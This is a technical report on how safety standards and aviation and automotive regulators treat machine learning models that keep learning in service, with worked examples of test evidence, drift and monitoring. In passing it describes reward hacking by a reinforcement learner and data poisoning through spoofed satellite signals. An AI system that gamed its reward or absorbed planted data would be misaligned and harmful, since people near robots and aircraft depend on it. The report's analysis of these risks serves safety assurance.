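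Under the terms of reference that WP.29 revised in March 2026, the new group collects use cases and definitions, reviews existing standards and prepares a reference document of guiding questions and answers. It is not writing rules. The summary of the terms in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026) does not mention learning in service. At the same meeting, Sweden said that regulators would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI.

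Binding requirements are more likely to come from the separate group that maintains the UN rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's request for a new mandate, the group would review existing provisions and consider new ones, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The request does not specifically mention learning in service, so a government or an industry association would have to propose the topic.

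## ISO/IEC TR 5469: learning in service under general functional safety

Outside aviation and road transport, machines that could injure people mostly fall under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, or an industry-specific standard derived from it. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. ISO 26262 for cars is also derived from IEC 61508, as are standards for process plants and machinery.

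ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a guide for developers who use AI in safety-related systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It contains no requirements, but the committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 and other committees have adopted its ideas. The draft of the next IEC 61508 uses its classes of technology to determine which AI the standard covers. For AI that could affect a safety function, a note under one table limits learning to the development phase.

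### The technique tables of 2010

Part 3 of IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition is still current, contains the tables that grade software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). A rarely used function may fail in up to one in ten of the times it is needed at SIL 1, but in fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Two rows of the table on software architecture, AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, come close to online learning. Both have the same grades, including "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

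The first row concerns AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system. A network that finds people in camera images does neither. Read literally, the row applies to very little of what engineers now call AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, treats the row as covering AI in general, which is too broad.

Dynamic reconfiguration is more relevant. IEC had in mind, for example, a system that detects a failed processor and moves its tasks to working ones. But an annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 goes through the table row by row, and its example for this technique is "dynamic reconfiguration of weights due to individual robot learning", in contrast to regular updates, which people manage through a process. On this reading, a machine that changes its own weights uses a technique that IEC advises against from SIL 2 upwards.

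That is the closest the general standard comes to grading online learning, and it does so only loosely. The example comes from an informative annex written fourteen years after the table, and ISO and IEC add that the row is under review. They also call the robot's learning "active learning", which usually means that an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, so a developer searching the report for "online learning" would miss the passage.

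When justifying a not-recommended technique to the assessor, a developer should refer to an annex of the standard that lists the properties each stage of development is meant to achieve. For software architecture, these include predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. Online learning makes both hard to achieve. A developer might have a stronger case on a third property, fault tolerance, by arguing that a robot that relearns after a stone scratches its lens will still detect people. The assessor would then have to decide whether the added fault tolerance outweighs the loss of predictability.

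At SIL 1 the developer doesn't need this justification, but the rest of the standard still applies. The techniques in a separate table on modifications include analysing the impact of a change and reverifying the changed software. ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats both as applicable to AI. A robot that updated its weights once a minute would need both 1,440 times a day.

The railway software standard, EN 50716, has a similar table, with a row for AI and machine learning as a whole. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which describes a draft amendment, the table makes no recommendation at "basic integrity", the grade for functions below SIL 1. The working group wants to add examples of AI in non-safety-critical areas and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. These changes would make AI easier to use outside safety functions, but not within them.

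### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC note in the 2024 report that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. They propose a grid instead of a single grade for all AI. Its rows are usage levels, which describe how the AI affects a safety function. The examples below are for a robot that carries goods around a warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning in service |
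|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Detecting people so that the robot stops | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but can't make its decisions | Checking whether a camera lens is dirty | No |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | Generating the rules for the stop function | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can't decide automatically | Helping to design the lens check | No |
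| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Planning routes past people | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Counting pallets | Possible |

The columns are technology classes. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing safety standards. Simple models often qualify, such as a linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand or can check after training. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify the safety properties left uncovered and find other methods to demonstrate them. In Class III, no such methods are known. Parts of one product can fall into different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

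ISO/IEC TR 5469 restricts learning in the notes to this grid. For levels A1 to C, it allows "static (offline)" learning during development only. For level D, it considers online learning possible.

The restriction covers the whole row, including Class I, at every safety integrity level. Even a controller with one learned parameter, which an engineer could check by hand, has to be as fixed as a network with millions. At SIL 1, where IEC made no recommendation in 2010, the notes are therefore stricter than the standard they are meant to supplement. ISO and IEC give no reason in the notes, and they label the whole grid an example.

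Level C is where the restriction has its most surprising effect. ISO and IEC's example of this level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. Suppose an AI controller runs a chemical reactor, and a conventional shutdown system protects the plant. The shutdown system fails on 0.5% of the occasions when the plant needs it, which is good enough for SIL 2. The rate of accidents is

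$$\text{accident rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

If the pressure reaches the shutdown limit once in ten years, the plant can expect an accident about once in 2,000 years. If the controller then learns to run closer to the limit for a better yield, and triggers the shutdown system once a year, the expected interval falls to 200 years, even though the shutdown system works as well as before. So a conventional safety system around the AI is not enough to put the AI at level D. The developer must also show that the AI has no effect on the safety function, for instance by isolating it in a software sandbox and controlling what it can do.

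### A robot's detector, frozen and learning

In another annex, ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies the grid to a warehouse robot. Cameras supply images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so.

With a frozen network, the detector belongs at level A1 and in Class II. Level A1 applies because the detector is part of a safety system and can stop the robot without a human decision. To justify Class II, ISO and IEC list the properties the network needs and look for ways to demonstrate each one. For verifiability, the developer defines what counts as a correct distance image, decides which range of inputs to test, and traces the network's test results to the existing standards for safety sensors. The developer also decides in advance how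 much testing is enough.

There is still no settled way to approve the frozen detector. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, calls it an open question how developers can verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical uses. Class II implies that suitable methods exist, but the developer still has to convince an assessor that they are good enough.

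If the network keeps learning from the images of each shift, its usage level stays the same, because it still decides when the robot stops. The note for level A1 then rules out the learning, whatever the technology class. TR 5469 does not work through this case, but the class would probably change from II to III. The developer can't decide in advance when testing is complete, because the network keeps changing after it passes the tests. ISO and IEC also expect developers to confirm the acceptance criteria during development, so the criteria can't be ones that only later versions could meet. In the cell for A1 and Class III, TR 5469 states that no suitable set of properties and methods is known.

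The developer might try to keep the learning by using the network for a less critical task, such as planning routes, while a conventional laser scanner stops the robot. If the network learned a short cut through the packing area, the scanner would have to act more often. This puts the network at level C, where it still has to be frozen. To reach level D, it would need a task that doesn't affect the stop function, such as counting pallets. It could then learn without restriction, but it would no longer help protect people.

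### Learning, drift and change in the text

The text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 is less strict than the notes to the grid. In a passage on automation, ISO and IEC acknowledge that some machine learning systems adapt to changing conditions and even acquire entirely new functions. They warn that such systems can depart from their original specification and are hard to validate, so developers should consider them "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. The note allows only offline learning at the same levels. Neither is a requirement, so a developer could cite whichever suited the case, but an assessor would probably prefer the note because it is more specific.

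The main reason, given in the introduction, is that if a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" behaviour, which undermines the verification and validation. The FAA has the same concern about the original safety case, and the concern applies even when every change is an improvement.

ISO and IEC also explain that learning from accurate data can make a model worse, because common cases accumulate and outweigh rare ones. Suppose the developer trained the warehouse detector on 100,000 images, of which 5,000 showed someone crouching. In service the robot collects 10,000 images a day, and one of them shows a crouching person. If the detector learned from all the images equally, after 90 days it would have seen a million, and the share with a crouching person would have fallen from 5% to about 0.5%. Further training could then lower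 the detector's average error while making it miss more crouching people.

This would undo the balance that the developer deliberately gave the data. Elsewhere in the report, ISO and IEC suggest including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, in proportion to the risk. Data from service contain these events only as often as they happen. A developer could correct for this by giving the rare images more weight, but the robot would first have to recognise which images were rare.

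Reinforcement learning brings two further problems. The first is that a system may find a way to collect its reward without doing what the designer wanted. In ISO and IEC's example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people follows the same people around and may miss something critical elsewhere. They suggest that an independent system could check the reward claims and learn to counter the first system. If the checking system kept learning in service, it would also need approval. The second problem is exploration, since a system that learns by trial has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. ISO and IEC warn particularly about random exploration by a system that controls an industrial process and is still connected to the dangerous part.

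Drift, however, gives developers a reason to want models that change. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a technician replaces a sensor with one that has a different bias voltage, or when winter changes the light. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for the same input. For example, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, but 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A model trained at the lower speed to classify a person one metre away as safe would be wrong after the operator raised the speed, even though the camera images would be the same.

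For such cases, ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that systems should ideally detect drift, tell it apart from noise and "adapt to changes over time". Such adaptation need not involve online learning, because the report describes selecting or reweighting the training data and then retraining the model, which a developer can do offline. The report adds that updates raise safety questions, such as when it is safe to install an update and how to detect that it has failed. Where retraining isn't feasible, a model may estimate correction factors from its inputs. As with the self-calibrating camera, this can be done without changing any weights.

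Drift is difficult to detect. The early drift detection method, one of those ISO and IEC name, measures how long a model goes between mistakes and raises an alarm when the gaps shorten, so it needs to know which answers were wrong. A robot that fails to see a person usually receives no sign of its error unless another sensor sees that person or the robot hits them. A person detector that learned in service would need the same information to correct itself, so it would usually be unable to learn from missing a person, its most dangerous kind of error.

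The most permissive passage is a comment on the table for modifications. ISO and IEC write that a developer should plan for every foreseeable reason to change a model, including "explicitly planned continuous changes", and define in advance what happens in each case. A planned continuous change could be a small update every night. The passage might therefore allow online learning if the developer had set out the procedure before approval. However, the annex deals with Class I technology, and the same table includes reverification after changes, so the passage supports planned retraining better than unchecked changes to a neural network.

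### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are developing the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The committee registered the requirements part in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The examples part was still at the committee draft stage when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

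The series covers the same uses of AI as the report, and the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, states that the scope has not changed. The scope doesn't mention online learning. The committee could turn the note on offline learning into a requirement, soften it to match the warning in the text, or leave it in the guidance part. The published descriptions of the project do not indicate which option it has chosen.

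That choice matters more because IEC's planned revision of IEC 61508 refers readers to other documents for guidance on AI. A voting draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), mentions AI only in its scope clause, which refers to guidance elsewhere. The general part is further along. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and its list of changes also includes a clarified scope for AI and references to external guidance (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

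The new edition will therefore probably contain no rule on online learning, but its scope clause could still determine whether the standard covers it. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reproduces the draft clause for the general part. The standard would apply to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft specifies only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A basic safety standard would thus define the classes that ISO and IEC offered as an example in 2024.

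This gives the developer of the frozen warehouse detector a route to compliance, which is to follow IEC 61508 and add whatever ISO/IEC TS 22440 requires. If the specification came out later than the standard, the developer couldn't complete that route until the specification was published.

If the learning detector belongs in Class III, it would have no such route, and the developer could not claim that the software met IEC 61508. This would be a scope exclusion, not a prohibition. The developer might instead argue that the detector belongs in Class II because new methods can demonstrate the necessary properties while the network learns. If the committee made offline learning a requirement in ISO/IEC TS 22440, that argument would fail however good the methods were, and what was a note under an example table would now be a condition of compliance with the general safety standard.

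The draft clause for the software part doesn't resolve this, because in the version BSI released for comment, the sentence naming Classes II and III is missing the words that specify whether the standard applies to them. If IEC removes AI from the technique tables, the row on AI fault correction should go, but the row on dynamic reconfiguration isn't labelled as AI and could stay. A developer planning a robot that learns at SIL 2 or above should check whether the published edition keeps that row, because if it does, the old advice against changing a system while it runs may still apply.

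## The reasons for excluding online learning, tested one by one

Regulators and standards committees agree more about the limit on learning than about the reasons for it. EASA states the limit in both issues of its concept paper without giving a reason alongside it. ISO and IEC give a reason in the introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469, but not in the notes that restrict learning. SAE and EUROCAE say only that offline learning limits risk. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit.

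Two strategy papers give the fullest explanations. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA writes that learning in operation would greatly complicate the assurance of "ever-changing software". It considers such learning incompatible with current certification processes and expects that allowing it would require large changes to regulations and guidance. The FAA is more specific in its roadmap, warning that online learning can produce versions that nobody can qualify and that systems can learn something false. It adds that users need to know how a system operates and malfunctions.

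Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's caution to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, although they are mainly explaining the caps on assurance level. Two more reasons follow from EASA's general statements about AI, but EASA does not use them to argue against online learning.

| Reason | Source | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly changing software does not fit current certification | EASA, roadmap | Regulator |
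| Nobody can qualify every version | FAA | Regulator |
| The system may get worse or learn something false | FAA; ISO and IEC | Regulator; standards bodies |
| Behaviour moves away from what the developer tested | ISO and IEC | Standards bodies |
| Users need to know how the system behaves | FAA | Regulator |
| Each vehicle may learn something different | CLEPA | Industry association |
| Experience and accepted techniques are lacking | Bezzecchi and colleagues | Commentators |
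| Attackers may supply false data | EASA's general warning about data poisoning | Inference |
| Investigators may be unable to reconstruct the system | EASA's general guidance on recording | Inference |

### The argument from fixed evidence

Most of the reasons that regulators and standards bodies give fit into a single argument:

1. An authority approves a model on evidence about that one identified model.
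2. Online learning turns it into a different model.
3. The evidence does not carry over to the different model.
4. No accepted method renews the evidence while the system is in service.
5. A developer who wants approval must therefore freeze the model.

Authorities currently work from evidence about one model. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects developers to document the whole path from raw data to deployed model so that an engineer can trace how each version was produced. In their slides on the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, and a performance figure applies to the version that produced it.

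But this practice comes from the methods that authorities accept, and the regulations themselves are broader. The FAA requires equipment to perform its intended function, and an applicant could try to show this with evidence about the learning process instead. The FAA and NASA have been studying the Overarching Properties, a framework that might accommodate such evidence. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that an applicant who uses it must establish three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect.

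For a runway detector that keeps learning, the statement of intent would have to cover how the detector may change. Innocuity would be harder to establish, since the developer would have to show that nothing the detector might learn later is dangerous. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, referring mainly to models that no longer learn.

### When a changed model is a different model

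Online learning changes the parameters by definition, but two models with different parameters can give the same outputs. If an engineer swaps two nodes in one layer of a neural network, along with their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. But a tiny change in the weights can reverse the answer for an image close to the line between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to how often the output changes, which is the more useful measure for safety.

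EASA already lets developers apply evidence about one set of parameters to another. The aircraft's processor may store each weight with fewer digits than the training computer did, and the developer shows once, before approval, that this conversion has not degraded the model. A system that learns in service would need the same demonstration after every update.

### What an update does to a test result

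The pedestrian detector in the earlier example passed about 3,000 independent tests without an error, which puts its error rate below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. The tests must be independent because a hundred frames of the same pedestrian provide little more evidence than one.

The detector then learns in service and now gives a different answer on a fraction $d$ of the inputs it meets. Where the two versions agree, the new one is wrong only if the old one was. Where they differ, the developer has to allow for the new one being wrong every time. So

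$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}} + d$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. If $d$ is 0.005, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.006.

If a detector that answers a yes-or-no question is wrong on at most one input in 1,000, learning can correct at most one error per 1,000. An update that changes five answers per 1,000 must therefore replace at least four right answers with wrong ones, which leaves an error rate between 0.004 and 0.006. This assumes that road conditions still match the tests. An update this large can be an improvement only if they don't, because the approval evidence is then out of date and the old error rate may have been much higher than 0.001.

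For small updates, the claim that evidence does not carry over is too strong. A developer can estimate $d$ cheaply, because nobody needs to know the right answers. It is enough to run both versions on the same representative recordings and count the disagreements. If 6,000 independent images produce none, $d$ is below about 0.0005 with 95% confidence, and the bound on the error rate rises only to 0.0015. (The developer can be at least 90% confident that both figures hold together.)

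Small changes add up, however. If $d$ is 0.005 every day, the bound reaches 1 after 200 days and is then useless. The developer could prevent this by always comparing the current version with the approved one and limiting the total disagreement. But the detector could then never move far from the approved model, even if changed conditions required it to.

### Testing every version

The alternative is to test each new version from scratch. If 100 aircraft each learn once a day for a year, they produce 36,500 models. Testing each model on 3,000 cases would take 109.5 million test cases, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one. These figures support the FAA's view that nobody can qualify every version.

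The example pessimistically assumes that every aircraft learns every day, that nothing carries over from one version to the next, and that each version needs fresh cases. But it also optimistically assumes that no version makes an error in testing and that one error in 1,000 is good enough. A function that could tolerate only one error in 100,000 would need 100 times as many cases.

The assumption about fresh cases makes the most difference. A developer could collect one test set and run every version on it. With 3,000 cases, a model whose error rate was just above 0.001 would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so over 36,500 tests a good many bad models could get through. To be 95% confident that none did, the developer would need

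$$n = \frac{\ln(36{,}500/0.05)}{0.001} \approx 13{,}500$$

cases in the shared set. A processor that handles 50 images a second could run them in four and a half minutes, while the aircraft stands in the hangar.

The obstacles are therefore how the test results are used and what the tests cover, rather than the amount of testing. The calculation is valid only if test results never influence the learning, and keeping only the updates that pass would break that condition, as it did for the pedestrian detector. The developer could avoid this by stopping all learning at the first failure and restoring the approved weights, but the model would then be frozen. A stored test set also leaves out conditions that the developer did not foresee, which are the conditions that learning in service is meant to handle.

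Test results are also only part of the evidence. EASA's learning assurance requires a check that the data represent the conditions of use, and a nightly test does not repeat that check. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA writes that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. With online learning, some of those data do not yet exist when the authority makes its decision.

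No accepted method renews the evidence while a system is in service, but not long ago none covered frozen neural networks either. According to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, a response to a 2018 act of Congress, existing assurance practices did not consider the data-driven side of machine learning. Regulators then started work on new methods, and they could do the same for online learning.

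The conclusion about freezing follows only where safety depends on the model's output. If another part of the vehicle kept every possible output harmless, the authority would need much less evidence about the model.

### Data that nobody has checked

Before approval, engineers can inspect the training data, correct the labels and add rare cases. A detector that learns in service trains on whatever data it encounters, which also makes it easier to attack. EASA's roadmap lists data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, as a weakness of AI that needs better understanding and specific countermeasures. An attacker has to get these examples past the developer to poison a model that learns offline, whereas a model that learns in service can pick them up from its surroundings.

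Suppose someone transmits false satellite signals near the flying school's airfield, so that receivers place the aircraft 10 metres to one side. A frozen runway detector is unaffected, because it uses only the camera. A learning detector is trained using the satellite position as the correct answer. If each approach moves its estimate 2% of the remaining way towards the false position, the estimate will be off by 8.7 metres after 100 approaches, and it will recover only slowly once the transmissions stop. The pilot also loses the camera as a check on the satellite position, because both are now wrong in the same direction.

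A developer could screen the data, for example by letting the detector learn only when the satellite position and the instrument landing system agree. That check would exclude airfields with no instrument landing system, which may be where the detector most needs to improve. Offline retraining also uses service data, and a bad recording that gets through affects the whole fleet instead of one aircraft. But retraining gives people time to examine the data and test the result before anyone flies with it. Poor data is therefore a strong reason against unrestricted online learning, but less so when the system learns only from a few well-checked sources.

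### Aircraft and cars that grow apart

When every aircraft carries the same model, the manufacturer can pool their flight hours to estimate its failure rate. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly three hours a day for a year, 109,500 hours in all, and the detector never fails. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 36,500 hours. If the model on each aircraft updates itself every night, each version flies only three hours. Three hours without a failure are only enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about one an hour.

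Online learning also makes defects harder to deal with. When every aircraft runs the same frozen model, a single pilot's report is enough to establish that they all have the defect. If the models have diverged, the manufacturer would have to test each aircraft to find out which ones have it.

Aircraft of the same type already differ from one another, however. Brakes wear, engines lose efficiency, and each magnetic compass has its own correction card. Mechanics measure the wear and replace the part when it reaches a limit. A limit on how far a learning system's outputs may differ from the approved model's would work similarly and would answer much of the objection.

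The comparison fails on one point, because the thickness of a brake lining is closely related to how well the brake works, while an average rate of disagreement can stay low even after a dangerous change. If people crossing at night in heavy rain appear in one input in 2,000, a detector could stop recognising them altogether and still disagree with the approved model on only 0.05% of inputs. Developers would need a separate limit for each condition that matters, and would have to think of those conditions in advance.

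Another answer is to give every aircraft or car the same update at the same time. Experience from across the fleet could then be combined again, at least between updates. But any error in what was learned would reach the whole fleet at once, and each shared version would still need its own evidence.

### Crews who can no longer predict the system

The FAA wants pilots to understand well how automation works and fails, and it gives user education as one reason for separating learned AI from learning AI. In Issue 02, EASA says that explanations should help users anticipate what an AI system will do. In its September 2026 paper, EASA adds that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

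A pilot might notice in October that the detector often misses the runway in low sun, and learn to look up in those conditions. If by March the detector works better in low sun but worse in haze, the pilot will be careful at the wrong time. A colleague who flies all ten of the school's aircraft would have to remember a different set of weaknesses for each, none of which matches the training manual.

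Freezing a model does not make it fully predictable, because its response to a new input remains hard to foresee. Crews also cope with equipment changes all the time, but a normal software update comes with a notice and, if necessary, training, whereas an online update happens unannounced. A display showing when the detector was unsure would help, provided that learning did not also change what "unsure" meant.

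This reason is serious for functions where a person has to step in after a failure. It matters much less for sensor calibration, another use of machine learning that EASA mentions, if no pilot has to anticipate what the model does.

### Investigators who cannot reconstruct the system

EASA includes safety investigators among the people who need explanations of an AI system's behaviour. In Issue 02, it also gives two purposes for recording data: monitoring the system in service and supporting investigations. Both are possible with a learning system, and storage is not much of a problem. A network with five million four-byte weights takes up 20 megabytes, so saving a copy every day for a year would need 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

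A system that learns during the flight is harder to record. At ten updates a second, saving the weights after each one would take 200 megabytes every second. The recorder could instead keep the weights from the start of the flight and all later inputs, so that investigators could repeat the learning afterwards. This works only if their computer reproduces the original arithmetic exactly, because small rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates.

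Even with a perfect copy of the weights, investigators can see only what the detector would do, not why it learned to do it. To find the cause, they can examine the developer's training data if the model was frozen. But if the model kept learning in service, the cause may be images from approaches that other pilots flew months earlier, so someone would have to keep those images too.

Another reason for excluding online learning is responsibility. The FAA writes that the regulatory system relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs, and that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything. If a detector became faulty by learning from an operator's flights to a badly surveyed airfield, the designer could reasonably object to being held responsible for the fault. A regulation or a contract could settle who is responsible, but the FAA proposes neither in its roadmap.

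Of the four practical reasons, the difficulty of investigation is the weakest argument for excluding online learning completely. It supports requiring the system to record and keep the right data, and a developer could build that in from the start.

### Freezing a model does not freeze the world

Luettig and colleagues conclude from their review that certification needs to support the continuous evolution of AI. Their conclusion points to the main objection to freezing a model, which is that runways, vehicles and weather patterns change while the model does not. The evidence supporting a frozen model can therefore become outdated, just as it can for a learning model.

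The earlier arithmetic shows how. Suppose the frozen pedestrian detector passes its 3,000 tests, and a few years later 5% of its inputs come from conditions that the tests did not include. If it is wrong on one in ten of those, its overall error rate may be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.006$$

This is the same figure as for the learning detector whose answers changed on 0.5% of inputs. The frozen case is worse in one respect, because the version number still matches the approval file and nothing prompts anyone to check again.

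Regulators reply that people can monitor drift and respond with retraining. EASA told Halldale that continuous monitoring in service would detect deviations and emerging risks, and its roadmap says the results may require retraining. The FAA expects developers to consider, from the beginning, the range of conditions a product will meet over its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would use the same continuing safety programme as it does for conventional equipment.

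This reply is good but limited, and it is strengthened by the fact that some drift is a fault the system should report. Luettig and colleagues tested the approval methods on ADIMA, a prototype that recognises the type of lamp attached to an aircraft computer by comparing the lamp's electrical characteristics with laboratory measurements. ADIMA is also meant to detect when a lamp is wearing out. A version that learned in service could gradually come to classify the worn lamp as normal. The crew would then have a dead lamp that the system reported as healthy, a failure that Luettig and colleagues grade as major.

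But monitoring and retraining take time. The FAA recognises that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one. If the runway detector first makes errors in snow in December, and collecting images, retraining, testing and approval take four months, the new version arrives after the snow has melted. Until then, the pilot can switch the detector off and land by eye, with little disadvantage in clear weather. A driverless car in traffic, however, can't safely switch off its pedestrian detector while it waits for an update.

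When drift changes the right answer for a familiar image, monitoring and online learning both need an independent source of right answers, so neither has an advantage. Online learning does have an advantage with local conditions, because a manufacturer may never find it worthwhile to retrain and reapprove a model for one remote airfield, whereas a detector on an aircraft that flies there every day would have the data to adapt.

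The FAA, SAE and EUROCAE do not compare the risk of an outdated frozen model with the risk of one that keeps learning. There is good reason to think that a frozen model is easier to approve, but without that comparison there is much less evidence that it is always safer.

### Not yet assurable, or unsafe in principle

The documents suggest that authorities exclude online learning because nobody can yet show that a particular system is safe, not because they believe that no such system could be safe. EASA justified its strong limitation in 2023 with the words "at this stage", and used them again when it described the 2025 rule proposal. The FAA calls learning systems a research topic and suggests ways it might one day assure them. The aviation blogger flyingforaliving, in *Static vs. Dynamic*, reads the agency's position the same way, as "not yet" and perhaps not for years.

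Two of the stated reasons are less absolute than they sound. The FAA says that it is not possible to qualify each version, but this rules out only one method of approval. ISO and IEC warn that a system's behaviour can move away from what the developer tested. Such a system lacks evidence of safety, but it could still be safe.

The stronger claim does hold for learning without restrictions. If a detector can adopt any weights and learns from anything it encounters, some sequence of images would teach it to ignore pedestrians, and no test before release can rule that sequence out. Once engineers limit what the detector can learn from and how far it can depart from the approved model, its safety depends on whether those limits work, which a developer can investigate and an authority can judge.

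## How a frozen model may be updated

A developer whose runway detector cannot learn in service can still replace it with a better version. EASA, the FAA and ISO all rely on this alternative to online learning. The aircraft or car records data, and engineers watch for signs that conditions have changed. If conditions have changed, the developer retrains the model offline, tests it again and submits the new version for approval as a change to the product.

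### What EASA and ISO expect after release

EASA's Issue 02 spreads the relevant objectives over almost a hundred pages. ISO/PAS 8800 puts the corresponding provisions for cars in clause 14, "Measures during operation".

| Task | EASA, Issue 02 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the monitoring | SA-02: identify the data to record for the continuous safety assessment. SA-03: define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods | 14.4, planning for operation and continuous assurance |
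| Monitor the system in use | EXP-04: indicate the level of confidence in the output. EXP-05: check that inputs stay within the operational design domain. EXP-06: check that outputs stay within performance limits. EXP-07: check that confidence stays at the specified level | 14.6, measures to assure safety during operation |
| Record data | EXP-08: record the results of these checks. EXP-09: provide the means to record and retrieve operational data | 14.7, field data collection |
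| Evaluate the data | ORG-03: run a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and in-service events | 14.5, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument; 14.8.1, field risk evaluation |
| Change the model | RU-01: assess the impact of reusing a trained model. CM-01: control versions, changes and records | 14.8.3, retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment |

The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which a model is meant to work. EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. For example, if a developer tested a detector mostly at midday and occasionally in low sun, a fleet that flies mainly on winter afternoons is still within the range, but its inputs are distributed differently from those in the tests.

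For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. A certification maintenance requirement is a check that an operator must repeat at fixed intervals, so checking for drift could become a scheduled maintenance task. EASA has not yet developed guidance on SA-03 for the other domains.

The recorded data have three users. The airline or flying school uses them in its own safety management, the developer uses them for the continuous safety assessment, and accident investigators use them to reconstruct events. Only the investigators need crash-protected memory, and one recorder may serve all three. Recording has to start no later than the AI system does and continue for as long as it operates. The data should allow an engineer to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during each deviation and, as far as possible, just before it. (EASA's cross-reference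 in SA-02 to "MOC EXP-04-2" appears to be a misprint for MOC EXP-09-2, which contains this last provision.)

ISO has a separate subclause, 14.8.2, on countermeasures to risks found in the field, and another on guidance for safe operation. A carmaker may therefore be able to deal with a problem without retraining the model, for example by disabling a function in heavy rain.

EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 has similar elements, with organisations defining measurable performance indicators, detecting deviations and keeping traceable records. In all these documents, the onboard system may warn the pilot or driver, or hand over to a conventional backup, but only the developer changes the model.

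### New lights at one airfield

Suppose an airfield installs bright flashing lights on both sides of its runway threshold and keeps them on in daylight. The detector was trained on images labelled with the four corners of each runway. Two corners of this runway now have a light beside them that appears in none of those images.

The system may not detect that anything has changed. For this landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather as the main operating parameters, and adds image brightness and contrast. None of these describes runway lighting, so a monitor that only compared them with their limits would probably miss the change. A monitor that analyses the image itself, of the kind EASA and Daedalean studied, would do better, but EASA acknowledges that this is much harder than checking a few sensor readings. The other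 warning sign is the network's confidence in its output.

On the first few approaches, the model's confidence drops and the display marks the guidance as unreliable. The pilot decides what to do next and, in clear weather, can switch the guidance off and land by eye. The recorder stores images, outputs, confidence values and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

Storing every image would be wasteful. An uncompressed image of 512 by 512 colour pixels takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so ten images a second would fill 1.4 gigabytes in a three-minute approach. EASA suggests choosing what to record by the network's uncertainty and by its disagreement with the satellite position or the instrument landing system. This finds unusual cases efficiently but doesn't show how common they are, so the developer also needs a random sample of ordinary approaches.

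Under SA-03, the developer has already decided how many warnings should trigger an investigation. Suppose it expects low confidence on 1% of approaches, and this airfield has 80 approaches a month. If the threshold is four low-confidence approaches in a month, the count will reach it by chance in fewer than one month in 100. But a developer that monitors 100 such airfields should expect almost one false alarm a month, and a higher threshold would make it slower to notice real problems. The first month with the new lights produces 12 low-confidence approaches, which is too many to be chance.

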